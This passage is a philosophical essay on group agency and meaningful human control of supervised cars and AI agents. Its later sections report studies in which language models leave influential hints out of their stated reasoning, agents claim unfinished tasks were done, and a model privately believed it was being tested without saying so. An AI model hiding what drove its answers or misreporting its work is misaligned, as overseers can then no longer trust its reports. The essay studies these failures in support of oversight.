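Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, set out the general strategy behind such arguments. They describe beliefs, desires and free action by their roles, argue that rational agency requires only states that play those roles, and then show that companies can have such states. Their example is Acme, a company that makes industrial chemicals and aims to be both profitable and environmentally responsible. When its board considers a new line of steel additives, the members reason from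 Acme's commitments instead of their own. They may vote to drop the environmental commitment because it has become too expensive, even if every one of them cares about the environment. Björnsson and Hess call Acme's commitments "rationally equivalent" to beliefs, desires and intentions because they change with circumstances and guide what the company does, and their argument doesn't depend on whether the commitments actually are beliefs, desires and intentions.

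Together, these commitments make up what the philosopher Carol Rovane calls a rational point of view, from which an agent deliberates about what to do. Acme's is fairly coherent: it covers facts, values and Acme's own situation, and the company usually resolves conflicts within it. This makes it easier to attribute weighing to Acme, and weighing is the hardest step to attribute to a group. As long as Acme keeps its environmental commitment, it can treat pollution as a reason against making additives, whether or not any employee personally minds pollution.

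It is less clear that a supervised car and its driver together have a rational point of view. Engineers gave the software its objectives and the driver has her own, but the two may have no process for reconciling them. When the software's objective is to keep to the speed limit and the driver would rather slow down near a school, there is no equivalent of the board meeting where Acme's members work out what Acme is committed to.

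Many critics of group agency would reject the argument at an earlier step, because they deny that something counts as a belief just because it plays the role of one. A thought experiment by Ned Block supports them. He imagined the citizens of China interacting in the same pattern as the neurons of a brain, and most people find it hard to believe that the nation could then be in pain.

In *Group Action Without Group Minds*, Silver tries to avoid this dispute. On his view, sensitivity to reasons makes behaviour an action, and mental states matter only because they supply that sensitivity in creatures like us. A group needs some internal states that register its reasons and move it to act on them, and its members can provide those states. If analysts at Amazon find that buying Whole Foods makes sense only below a certain price, whether Amazon buys it will depend on the price it can negotiate.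 Silver thinks this is enough for Amazon to act for a reason, whether or not it has a mind.

Silver borrows his test from the literature on reasons-responsiveness, citing Fischer and Ravizza. He suggests that an agent should respond to sufficient reasons in a suitably high proportion of the scenarios where they exist. Like the tracking condition, this test requires enough successes but doesn't require them to form a pattern. The successes in the Amazon example happen to form one too, because a price limit that excludes one price excludes every higher one.

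### How a cockpit remembers

*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) analyses a system in which instruments do part of the work, unlike companies, which consist largely of people. It treats the whole cockpit of an MD-80 airliner as a cognitive system, drawing on an airline's operations manual, Hutchins's experience as a pilot and his observations on more than 100 flights.

An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight. As the aircraft slows down to land, the crew must extend panels called slats and flaps, which enlarge the wings and give them enough lift at lower speeds. If the aircraft flies too slowly for its wings' current shape, it can stall, meaning the wings no longer produce enough lift and it loses height. The lowest safe speed for each shape depends on the aircraft's weight, so the crew must calculate these speeds for every landing.

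About half an hour before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display. If it shows 121,600 pounds, she opens a booklet to the card for 122,000 pounds. The card lists a minimum speed of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats extended, and so on down to a landing speed of 128. She reads the speeds aloud, and both pilots slide small markers called speed bugs to those speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. Later, the pilot flying sees the needle on his dial near the first bug and calls for the next slat or flap setting, and his colleague moves the handle.

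When the aircraft slows towards 227 knots, the crew has a reason to extend the slats. No single instrument registers this, because the right speed for extending them depends on the aircraft's weight, and speed and weight appear on separate displays. The booklet gives the speed for that weight, and the bug marks it on the airspeed indicator. The pilot doesn't need to remember the number 227 or even read it. He sees that the needle is close to a mark and knows which setting the mark stands for.

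Hutchins therefore denies that speed bugs improve a pilot's memory. They allow the larger system to do the remembering, while the pilot does the easier task of judging the distance between two marks. Pilots have found further shortcuts of this kind, including one that the designers never intended. An orange bug marks the target speed for the final approach, and its base is about ten knots wide, so a pilot can check whether the aircraft is within five knots of its target by seeing whether the needle points at any part of the bug.

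The example is good evidence for distributed detection and classification, because whether the cockpit recognises low speed depends on how its components connect as well as on how well each one works. If a pilot opens the booklet at the wrong card, the cockpit will recognise low speed too early or too late at every stage, even though the bugs on the two dials will match and the display, the dials and the pilots' eyes may all work perfectly. Either pilot can catch the mistake by comparing two numbers, since each card shows the weight it applies to and the crew normally posts it just below the weight display.

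The pilots, however, do the weighing. They know that a stall near the ground could kill everyone on board, so they treat the airspeed needle's approach to the speed bug as a reason to act. Memory may also be easier to distribute across a system than recognition. Hutchins says that the cockpit remembers because it creates a state, saves it and later uses it to organise what happens. A diary could be part of such a process, but no one would suppose that it understands why its owner's appointments matter.

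Hutchins describes his account as somewhat stylised, and it covers how the arrangement is meant to work more than how it fails. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that his approach improved on studying pilots individually but still falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint cognitive system.

### Is coordinated detection enough?

In 2006, the philosophers Ish Haji and Michael McKenna each concluded, for different reasons, that collectives probably don't meet the requirements for responsibility.

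List reports that Haji thinks groups face an "uphill battle" to qualify as the ultimate originators of their actions. Haji also requires that an agent's beliefs and desires not come from processes that entirely bypass its capacity to deliberate and reflect. This requirement looks hard for a company to meet, since any commitments it has come from its members' activities.

Björnsson and Hess reply that a human being's commitments depend in much the same way on events inside her that are not her own doing. They argue that this doesn't undermine her control as long as her commitments and reasoning reliably shape those events in turn. A company's commitments shape its members' work, so Björnsson and Hess see no special difficulty for companies. In any case, Haji's doubt is mainly about whether a mechanism is the group's own, and a group could recognise reasons through a mechanism that someone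 else had installed.

According to Björnsson and Hess, McKenna finds it highly doubtful that actual corporations are sensitive to a wide enough range of reasons, although Silver notes that he grants them some responsiveness. A company that recognised only changes in price, for example, would not be regularly receptive. Björnsson and Hess answer that a corporation can make rich use of human cognition while keeping its own autonomy. In a company with ten thousand employees, somebody would recognise almost any reason.

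That reply is too quick, because a company does not recognise everything that its employees recognise. Björnsson and Hess themselves describe subordinates who prepare proposals for a board and leave out the greener options. Even a board of environmentalists may then approve a harmful plan without knowing there was an alternative. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, imagines a company whose constitution makes environmental reasons inadmissible in its decisions. Every employee might see the destruction of a forest as a reason to stop, but the company still could not take it into account. So to answer McKenna, we need to know which of the reasons its employees recognise can affect the company's decisions, and there could be very few.

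A more basic objection is that a system can detect a wide range of things in a coordinated way without appreciating reasons. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that set its goals, and a capacity to act on both. He accepts that one can interpret a thermostat as meeting this definition. But he argues that a responsible agent must also be able to make normative judgements about its options and be guided by them. A thermostat can turn on the heating when a nursery gets cold, but it cannot judge that the cold is bad for the baby.

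A thermostat that balanced the cold against the price of electricity would satisfy all three conditions proposed earlier. Either it recognises reasons, which is hard to believe, or the conditions leave something out.

Silver compares groups with termites, which react to their surroundings and may even represent them. He doubts that termites represent how their behaviour in those surroundings bears on their goals. He thinks that appreciating a reason requires this further representation, and that groups achieve it because their members do. This requirement would also exclude the thermostat. It suggests a fourth condition, that something in the system must represent how the possible actions bear on what the system is trying to achieve or protect.

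Some philosophers also require the capacity to care about people. Piovarchy reports Thompson's argument that groups can have attitudes only towards propositions, such as the proposition that they have culpably broken a rule, and not towards people, so they cannot care about people or apologise sincerely. Two reviewers of Piovarchy's article suggested in reply that caring might be valuing something and acting accordingly, as when a company buys safety equipment for its employees even though this reduces its long-term profits. Thompson's requirement also seems stricter than receptivity, because a doctor at the end of a long shift can recognise a patient's pain as a reason to act without feeling anything for the patient. But this won't persuade anyone who thinks that a person can't really grasp a moral reason without caring about people, and they will have even stronger doubts about machines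 than about groups.

### When machines replace the members

Most of these arguments depend on human members, though at different points. Silver is the most explicit, saying that groups don't need minds of their own because they have us to do the work for them.

In Hess's piecemeal case, each employee responds sensibly to the part of the problem she can see. Software could take over some of these decisions. A purchasing program might drop a solvent because its price had risen, and a scheduling program might avoid a process that often led to stoppages. ACME would then pollute less, but the claim that it had recognised the pollution would be weaker, because at least some of the human employees probably understood what the costs had to do with the river, and this understanding may have guided their responses.

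Björnsson and Hess's functional argument does not mention human beings, and if a state's role is all that matters, a machine could in principle have the state. Their account of moral recognition relies much more on people. Acme works out whether its conduct meets its moral commitments by consulting members, committees and outside experts, and the reply to McKenna depends entirely on access to human cognition. If sensors and models replace the employees, the company can recognize only the reasons that those sensors and models can register and pass on.

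Silver's argument is stronger. He imagines managerial software that takes in a firm's market position, represents the best strategy and issues directives, so that employees need only understand what to do. He thinks the firm would still be acting, even though software handled all its reasons. He also allows that one could design robots that act on how their behaviour bears on their goals, but he leaves open whether this would give them minds. By this standard, recognition depends on what the machine represents. A program has a better claim to recognise the reason to brake if it predicts that keeping to this speed would injure the cyclist, and has avoiding injury among its goals, than if it merely links a certain shape with a command to brake.

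In the cockpit, instruments took over detecting and classifying, while the pilots still weighed the reasons. One could object that people can do the weighing in advance. The crew relies on the speeds on the card, which others calculated long before the flight. Similarly, an engineer might judge that a cyclist in the car's path is always a reason to brake, and build that judgement into the software. A person would then have appreciated the reason, but earlier and in general terms. This is plausible for the kinds of situation that the engineer considered. If the software instead learned from examples which scenes call for braking, perhaps nobody considered the kind of scene now in front of the car. The claim that the system recognises the reason then depends on what the software represents, or on a driver who can step in.

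### One mechanism or two?

Whether the driver's abilities count depends on whether she and the software belong to the same mechanism. For example, Fischer and Ravizza infer that because Fred, an agoraphobic, would leave his house in a fire, his mechanism could also have responded to his daughter's wedding. If terror of fire were a separate mechanism, his response to a fire would not be evidence that he could have responded to the wedding, and they would lose their ground for holding him responsible.

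Handovers between a machine and a person raise the same question. Suppose a cyclist within 1.5 metres of a car's path is a sufficient reason to slow down, and the reason is stronger the closer the cyclist is. The driver slows down for every cyclist within 1.5 metres, but the software slows down only for those within half a metre. The software drives where the lane markings are clear and hands over to the driver where they are faded. The markings don't affect how safe the cyclists are or how easy the cyclists are to see.

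| | Cyclist at 1.2 metres | Cyclist at 0.8 metres | Cyclist at 0.3 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faded markings, driver in control | Slows down | Slows down | Slows down |
| Clear markings, software in control | Does not slow down | Does not slow down | Slows down |

If car and driver form one mechanism, its pattern of recognition contains a reversal. Where the markings are faded, it recognises a cyclist at 1.2 metres as a sufficient reason, but where they are clear, it does not recognise even a closer cyclist, at 0.8 metres, as one.

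If we treat the software and the driver as two mechanisms, the reversal disappears, because each row of the table is orderly by itself and we never compare one row with the other. We would have made the system regular only by redescribing it, and the cyclists would be in as much danger as before. The buyer who would refuse a ticket at $5 million but not at $6 million could use the same defence, saying that another mechanism takes over at the higher price. If every scenario had its own mechanism, no pattern could be irregular, because no mechanism would give two answers to compare.

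Counting two mechanisms also makes the car harder to defend. On a road with clear markings, only the software's row would count, and the software misses two of the three cyclists. A manufacturer could not both cite the driver's better judgement as evidence of how well the system recognises reasons on those roads and then treat her as a separate mechanism when somebody points out the reversal.

There is still a serious argument for counting the driver and the software as two mechanisms. While the software drives, the driver only stands by in case she has to take over. She is like Frankfurt's intervener, who counts as a different mechanism when he steps in. If we can't learn anything about the agent he watches over from his abilities, perhaps we can't learn anything about the software from hers.

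This seems right for the software alone. But the tracking condition concerns the whole arrangement, including the people who designed it and those who rely on it. That arrangement includes a procedure for deciding who drives, which operates on every trip, even when it leaves the software in control. Frankfurt's intervener, by contrast, is an outsider whose help the agent has not arranged. If the agent had hired him and relied on him to step in at certain moments, it would be much more natural to assess the two together.

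Work on companies supports this distinction. Hess does not count a belief as a company's own if it was imposed in violation of the company's existing commitments, and compares such a belief to the effects of brainwashing or hypnosis. Silver holds that if managers push through an acquisition that the company has no reason to make, it isn't a corporate action. Both distinguish changes produced by the group's own way of working from changes forced on it. By analogy, a driver who takes over when the car alerts her to faded markings is part of the same mechanism as the software, but a passenger who grabs the wheel to frighten his friends is not.

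This test will not settle every case. A driver might take over without an alert because she has a bad feeling about the road ahead. If the manufacturer expects this and the controls are built for it, her intervention looks like part of the arrangement. If the manual forbids it, the answer is less clear. Still, the test depends on how the system works, not on whether the resulting pattern looks good, so nobody can use it to define an inconsistency away.

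Once we count the whole system as one mechanism, we have to judge the rule that combines its components as well as the components themselves. If an interviewer asked why the car slowed down for the cyclist at 1.2 metres but not for the one at 0.8, the true answer would be that the lane markings were clear in the second case, which has nothing to do with the safety of cyclists. The software consistently allows too little distance from cyclists, and the reversal appears only because the handover depends on lane markings.

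The manufacturer could remove the reversal by making the software as cautious as the driver. It could also keep the software's judgement as it is and change the rule so that the driver takes over in good time whenever a cyclist will come within 1.5 metres. The software would then have to detect and classify even cyclists it would not slow down for, and let the driver weigh whether to slow down.

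## Who judges the system's pattern, and by whose values?

Fischer and Ravizza's third party can't judge a supervised car's answers until he knows whose values and beliefs to use. In the concert-goer example, the interviewer had only one person's values to consider, and needed to learn only that she keeps the Sabbath. A supervised car has a driver, the engineers who designed it, a regulator that approved it, and perhaps a hire company that owns it, and they may want different things from its brakes.

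### One pattern, two sets of aims

Imagine a manufacturer whose main aim is to avoid paying damages. Where it sells its cars, courts nearly always hold manufacturers liable when a car hits someone on a marked crossing, and rarely when it hits someone elsewhere. The engineers therefore make the software brake only when the expected cost of claims is above €50,000. The driver, who relies on the software to brake, cares whether people get hurt and not where they cross. In every scenario in the table, the day is clear, the people are equally easy to see, and nobody is driving close behind.

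| Scenario | People in the car's path | Expected claims if the car does not brake | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person on a marked crossing | 1 | €100,000 | Yes |
| Three people on a marked crossing | 3 | €300,000 | Yes |
| One person 20 metres past the crossing | 1 | €10,000 | No |
| Three people 20 metres past the crossing | 3 | €30,000 | No |

The pattern is orderly if judged by the engineers' aims, since the car brakes in every scenario above a certain cost and in none below it. It contains a reversal, however, if judged by the driver's values, because the car brakes for one person on the crossing but not for three people just past it. Counting reversals can't settle which verdict is right, because somebody must decide which facts are reasons before the rule can be used to compare their strengths.

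The engineers' aims make the pattern understandable, but that isn't enough for the car to have control. Fischer and Ravizza also require receptivity to some moral reasons, and the cost of claims is hardly a moral reason.

An interviewer can also excuse almost anything if he may appeal to any party's aims. Suppose the car brakes for one pedestrian because the driver wants to spare him, but doesn't brake for three because the hire company wants to reduce wear on the brake pads. Somebody's aim explains each answer, but the answers together make no sense, because nothing explains why the driver's aims govern one case and the company's the other. The interviewer needs to know, before he sees the answers, which aims count and what happens when they conflict.

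### Near and distant reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, place the reasons of everyone involved on a scale according to how closely they influence what a system does. Proximal reasons, such as an intention to brake now, are simple and close to the action. Distal reasons are more general and usually more remote in time. A plan to get home is fairly distal, and a society's laws and norms are more so. When a car steers right, the driver's intention to leave the motorway explains the turn, but so do her plan to go to bed early and her wish to do well at work. Drivers typically have proximal reasons and governments very distal ones, so the scale also helps to sort the people who hold them.

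Their example is a dual-mode vehicle, which can drive itself or let a person drive. Lucy distrusts automation and is driving herself home in thick fog. The car beeps, cuts the engine and steers around a wreck she hasn't seen. This goes against her intention to keep straight on but serves her longer-term plan to get home safely. John reaches the wreck with the autopilot on. He knows he has a duty to stop and help, but he has worked late and doesn't feel like it. When the car slows, he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The car disconnects both controls and pulls over with its hazard lights on, and a voice orders him to get out and help.

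The car slows down when John tries to accelerate, which is absurd given what he wants that night but expected given the aims of the people who made the law on helping accident victims. John's own values support both verdicts, because he believes in the duty he is trying to avoid. An interviewer who consulted only John would still have to decide which of his reasons to use.

Both cars follow two rules. They respond to a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one, and among the remaining reasons, they respond to the most proximal. This gives the interviewer a ranking in advance, and if he knew the rules, he could have predicted what happened to Lucy and John. But the rules rank reasons by distance, while Fischer and Ravizza's requirement is about ordering them by strength. Suppose a driver wants to stop for an injured child where a regulation forbids stopping. The regulation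 is more distal than the driver's intention, so the car drives on. A defender of the rules could say that protecting life is also a distal reason, and more general than any regulation about stopping. This gives the right result, but only because the value of life happens to be general, whatever its importance.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present the two rules as one possible policy, which favours safety over the driver's freedom. They accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. They order the candidate reasons on a scale and leave the choice to policy-makers.

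### Motives and facts

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the items on the scale, which include intentions, plans, norms and values, are not, strictly speaking, reasons. He distinguishes motivating reasons, the mental states that move people to act, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. People can make this kind of mistake at any distance from the action, as easily when planning a career as when choosing which road to turn down.

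Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control must track normative reasons. On theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, a drug addict has motives but lacks control because she can't act on the good reasons she has to stop.

However, Fischer and Ravizza's interview seems to need both motivating and normative reasons. The man who fears coins has plenty of motivating reasons to avoid shops, and he fails the interview only when the interviewer turns to the facts. Normative reasons therefore limit what a person's values can make acceptable, but those values still matter.

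The choice of normative reasons also creates a problem for the tracking condition. Some reasons are agent-relative, such as the reason you have to visit a woman because she is your mother. Others are agent-neutral, meaning they are reasons for anyone. If you should visit her only because of the happiness it would produce, you have just as strong a reason to visit anyone else who would gain as much. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp points out that if they are right, no set of reasons belongs to a car's operator and not to its designer, so we can't find out who is responsible for a crash by asking whose reasons the car tracks. Defenders of the tracking condition could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. They could also settle for motivating reasons, but would then need a new justification for their theory. Veluwenkamp thinks the most plausible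 option is to assign responsibility using the tracing condition instead of tracking.

Agent-neutral reasons would be very useful to an interviewer, even if they may not help identify who is to blame. If danger to a pedestrian is a reason for the driver, the engineers and the regulator, the interviewer doesn't have to choose whose values to judge by. The car that brakes according to the cost of claims then shows a real reversal in its pattern, whatever its manufacturer wanted.

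This doesn't solve the whole problem, because people who agree that something is a reason can disagree about how much weight it should have. A parent who lives on a narrow street may want cars to slow to walking pace beside every parked van, while a commuter may accept slightly more risk to save ten minutes. Both recognise safety and time as reasons. There may be a correct way to weigh them, but an interviewer can only rely on somebody's judgement of what it is.

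### A week of reasonable decisions

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction between proximal and distal reasons to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many small steps without asking permission for each one. In their example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. During one week it declines a number of meetings, each time for a good reason, such as a full slot or a marginal topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so their requests lose out to older commitments to journalists and collaborators. By the end of the week the agent has tracked the proximal reasons almost perfectly, but it has turned away a disproportionate number of students and so missed a distal reason, which is that the head of the group regards mentoring them as one of her most important duties.

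Whether this agent seems regular depends on what an interviewer counts as a scenario. If each scenario is a single request, its answers are orderly and easy to explain. But if each is a week of requests, the students' loss of supervision is in some weeks a sufficient reason to decide differently, and the agent never recognises it. A car could have the same fault if its navigation software chose a sensible route for every trip but sent hundreds of cars a day past the same school.

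Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write down a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter, and when it must hand a decision back. Afterwards she reviews the agent's single actions and the patterns in them, and revises the agenda. An interviewer could use the agenda as his statement of the agent's values.

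The agenda is also an answer to Veluwenkamp. Even if the value of mentoring is a reason for everyone, the duty to mentor these particular students falls on their supervisor. Baum and colleagues therefore treat the reasons in an agenda as belonging to a person because of her role. They accept that this limits their account to cases in which there is such a person, as there is for the secretary agent. The supervised car, however, has a driver with duties to other road users, engineers with duties to customers, and a regulator with duties to the public. Each could write an agenda, but somebody would still have to combine them.

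The head of the group may discover from the week's refusals that she cares about mentoring more than she had written down, and revise her agenda to reflect that. But a less careful person might revise the agenda to fit whatever the agent had done, and then every pattern would look understandable. Baum and colleagues guard against this by also judging whether the agenda itself protected what the person's role required her to protect.

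### Would compatible representations supply a standard?

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require the people and the software in a system to have "appropriate and mutually compatible representations" of their tasks, their surroundings, the desired results, and one another's abilities and limits. As an example of failure, they describe a car whose driver believes the software is in control while the software's model assigns control to the driver, so nobody is steering.

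Components with compatible representations may not share a standard for judging the whole system. They could agree completely about who is steering and still respond to different things. Suppose a driver leaves more room for children than for adults, and the software represents only where pedestrians are and how they are moving. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask designers to decide whether the car also needs a pedestrian's height and age. With location and movement alone, the driver and the software might hand control back and forth without confusion, but a child's age could not count as a reason while the software drove.

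Compatible components can also share a mistake. If neither the driver nor the software treated three pedestrians as a reason to brake, their representations would match, but their pattern would be as strange as before.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do ask for more than agreement about tasks. They want designers to specify a "moral operational design domain", which describes the situations in which the system ought to operate and the moral reasons that matter there. The shared representations must include these reasons. For a car, the list might include safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people. This is much closer to what the interviewer needs, because everyone could consult the same list. But the list doesn't rank the reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons, and the people who hold them, may conflict, and they expect the domain's boundaries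 to remain blurred.

A company like Acme can settle such conflicts at a board meeting, and an interviewer can then judge it by its own commitments. The people responsible for a car could do something similar by publishing, before the car goes on sale, which reasons it should respond to and which take priority. This would stop anyone from searching for a suitable set of values after a crash, but it would not make the priorities right. A manufacturer could openly declare that its cars brake to avoid claims, and critics could then attack the declaration.

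### Whom should the interviewer ask?

Suppose the values are settled. The interviewer wants to go through actual and hypothetical scenarios with the system, as he would with a person, but no single part of it can answer for the whole.

He could question a spokesperson, such as an engineer from the manufacturer. She can explain what the car is for, say why one reason outweighs another, and answer his follow-up questions about a doubtful case. But she would describe the car as she believes it to be. A spokesperson for one of Hess's companies would likewise leave out any policy that had emerged without anyone choosing or noticing it. The engineer may also make the pattern sound tidier than it is. If she knows that the car should brake for pedestrians, she will probably say that it would brake for three of them.

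Software makes a worse spokesperson in some respects. Baum and colleagues note that a manager can ask a subordinate whether she sees why something matters and correct her if she doesn't, but has no guarantee that talking to an AI agent will change how it is disposed to act. They also cite Shapira and colleagues' study of agents in live use, in which some agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't.

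The interviewer could avoid relying on one person's view of the whole system by examining each component separately. He could test the camera, give the model images to label, and ask the driver what she would do. But he would miss anything that depends on how the components are connected, such as the reversal that appeared when lane markings determined who was driving. He would also miss a broken loudspeaker if he asked the driver about a cyclist directly, because his question would give her the information the loudspeaker should have delivered.

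Describing a scenario in words skips the work of detecting the relevant facts, which matters for models too. Baum and colleagues report that Kilov and colleagues found language models good at judging clearly laid out ethical cases but poor at picking out the morally relevant features among irrelevant details. A model that classifies a trapped child as a reason to stop may still miss the child in a long, cluttered report.

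The remaining option is to run the whole system through the scenarios, in simulation or on a test track, and infer the pattern from what it does. This tests the camera, the model, the driver and the handover together, and it would expose both the reversal and the broken loudspeaker. But it can't cover every combination of circumstances. If scenarios vary in only 30 yes-or-no respects, there are more than a billion combinations, and a strange pattern may appear only in those that nobody tried.

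Behaviour also doesn't show why the system failed to brake. Perhaps the camera missed the cyclist, or perhaps the driver saw him, knew she should brake and froze. Only the first is a failure of receptivity. Even repeated successes can mislead, because a car that brakes for people and a car that brakes for upright shapes of a certain size may behave identically in every test. And a driver who knows she is on a test track is likely to be unusually alert.

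An interviewer who wants to identify the system's pattern should therefore start with how the whole system behaves, because a spokesperson's account and a list of component tests can both omit a reversal that would injure someone. The interviewer still needs people to explain what the pattern was meant to achieve, and component tests to find where a failure came from.

### Do models report what moved them?

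If one of the components is a language model, the interviewer might try to save time by asking it for its reasons. Many recent models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. If this text showed what actually produced the answer, reading it would reduce the need to run thousands of scenarios.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint that ought not to matter. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions from the MMLU and GPQA benchmarks, with hints that pointed to an answer. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, a visual pattern, metadata attached to the question, and information that the model should not have had. When a hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning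 acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

These hints resemble Edward's Yankees cap. Suppose Edwina helped him only because of the cap but always said she did it because he was hurt. An interviewer who believed her would record an ordinary, humane pattern.

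Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using the same six kinds of hint, 498 questions and 41,832 runs. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 39.7 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9 per cent of the time. How a model was trained predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did. Models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency, at 35.5 per cent, followed by hints that invited the model to agree with the user, at 53.9 per cent.

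An interviewer who saw only the models' answers would usually not learn about the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgements of it in about 87.5 per cent of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their answers to the user. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it in the answer. A less troubling possibility is that answers are short and nobody had asked for a list of influences.

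Omissions may also be selective. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If models leave out certain kinds of influence, asking more questions will not average out the error.

These percentages are inexact because they depend on how acknowledgements are classified. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. On hints that invited agreement with the user, two of the methods matched each other barely more often than chance.

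The meaning of an omission is also disputed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Its experiments use small models and a prefix saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and count only the cases in which the model switches to that answer. A model might mention the professor even if the remark had no effect on its reasoning, so searching for the word "professor" can mislead in either direction. An omission might also be innocent, because the remark could lead a model to examine one option more closely and find a genuine argument for it, which would then be part of what produced the answer. The explanation would still be incomplete for the interviewer, who wants to know what the model would have answered without the remark and can't learn that from the written argument.

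The experimenters knew the hints had influenced the answers because they had asked the same questions with and without the hints and compared the results, rather than relying on the explanations. This favours inferring a pattern from behaviour, even for components that can explain themselves.

The models in the 2025 experiment are now old, and newer ones may give an interviewer less written reasoning to read. In a December note, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that OpenAI has reported a similar change, with GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team at Anthropic has therefore given more attention to methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

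One such method turns the activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe activations, the long lists of numbers that encode a model's state as it works. They train another to reconstruct each activation from its description alone. Both models score higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. If the second model can recover the numbers from a description, the description must carry information about them.

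The description need not carry that information in the ordinary meaning of its words, because training rewards only the reconstruction, not truth or clarity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked important findings with independent methods. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. This is a problem for an interviewer who relies on behaviour, because a model that detects a test may act differently outside it. Reading the model's internal activity could help the interviewer decide which test results to trust.

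Such tools cover only the model, though, so no description of its activations will show that the loudspeaker is broken or the driver is asleep.

### Patterns that only specialists can follow

An interviewer using such tools would have to be a specialist or depend on one. A pattern that only a few hundred engineers could follow may not be understandable in Fischer and Ravizza's sense.

A system's pattern isn't faulty just because it takes expertise to recognize. Most people could not predict what Tara, the wine expert, would buy, but another expert could, and either of them could explain to a novice why tannins matter to someone who enjoys wine. Similarly, an optical engineer might find that a car fails to detect pedestrians when the contrast between a coat and the road falls below a certain value. She can tell the driver that the car has trouble detecting people in dark coats on wet roads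 at dusk. The driver couldn't have discovered this pattern but can understand the explanation.

Now suppose the engineer can predict every failure from the activity of a few thousand units inside the model, but can't identify anything about the road, the weather or the pedestrians that the failures have in common. Like the rule about exactly three pedestrians, her predictions could be perfect without making sense of the failures as responses to reasons. More training would not help the driver here, because even the engineer doesn't understand the pattern in the required sense.

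Baum and colleagues set a similar standard for oversight when they reject a system that produces "a million machine-readable justifications no human can read", even if each justification is correct. They also want people to be able to challenge an agent's decisions that affect them, which requires explanations that outsiders can use. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement is weaker in this respect because it concerns whether the agent was in control. Tara controls what she buys even if nobody else in the shop could follow her reasons.

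The case is harder when the understanding is divided among several people. One engineer may know why the camera fails in fog, another why the model mislabels bicycles carrying shopping bags, and a psychologist why drivers respond late to a certain sound. Each can explain part of the pattern, but none can explain all of it. The third party is imaginary, so we can suppose he has learned what all three know. The pattern is understandable if one reasonable person with enough time could do this and see how the failures fit together, even if no such person exists. It would not be understandable if the combined account were too large for any one person to grasp, even if three experts each understood a part.

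## Can consistent components produce an inconsistent whole?

The driver and the software, which took turns in control depending on the lane markings, were each consistent alone, but their combined behaviour contained a reversal. A rule that combines the judgements of consistent components can also produce contradictory judgements about a single scenario.

### Three judgements about one object

Legal scholars first noticed the contradiction in courts with several judges. In a case from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, a defendant is liable exactly when there was a valid contract and his behaviour breached it. One judge accepts both claims. Another accepts only that there was a contract, and the third accepts only that the behaviour would have breached one. Each claim therefore has a majority, but two of the three judges reject liability. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of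 judgments*, argue that this problem, which they call the discursive dilemma, can arise in any group that has to form judgements on connected questions.

The same problem can arise with sensors and models. Suppose a car should brake hard exactly when the object ahead is a person and is in the car's path, since it can safely drive over a plastic bag. A camera model, a laser-scanner model and a remote operator each judge whether the object is a person, whether it is in the path and whether the car should brake hard. The car follows the majority on each question.

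| | Is the object a person? | Is it in the car's path? | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laser model | Yes | No | No |
| Operator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each component accepts braking exactly when it accepts both premises, so none has made a mistake in reasoning. But the car accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, because a different pair of components forms the majority on each premise and only the camera model accepts both.

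With more premises, a group can unanimously reject a conclusion even though a majority accepts each premise. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will vote for the guard only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. If each worker rejects a different one of these premises, each premise has the support of two workers, but all three vote against the guard.

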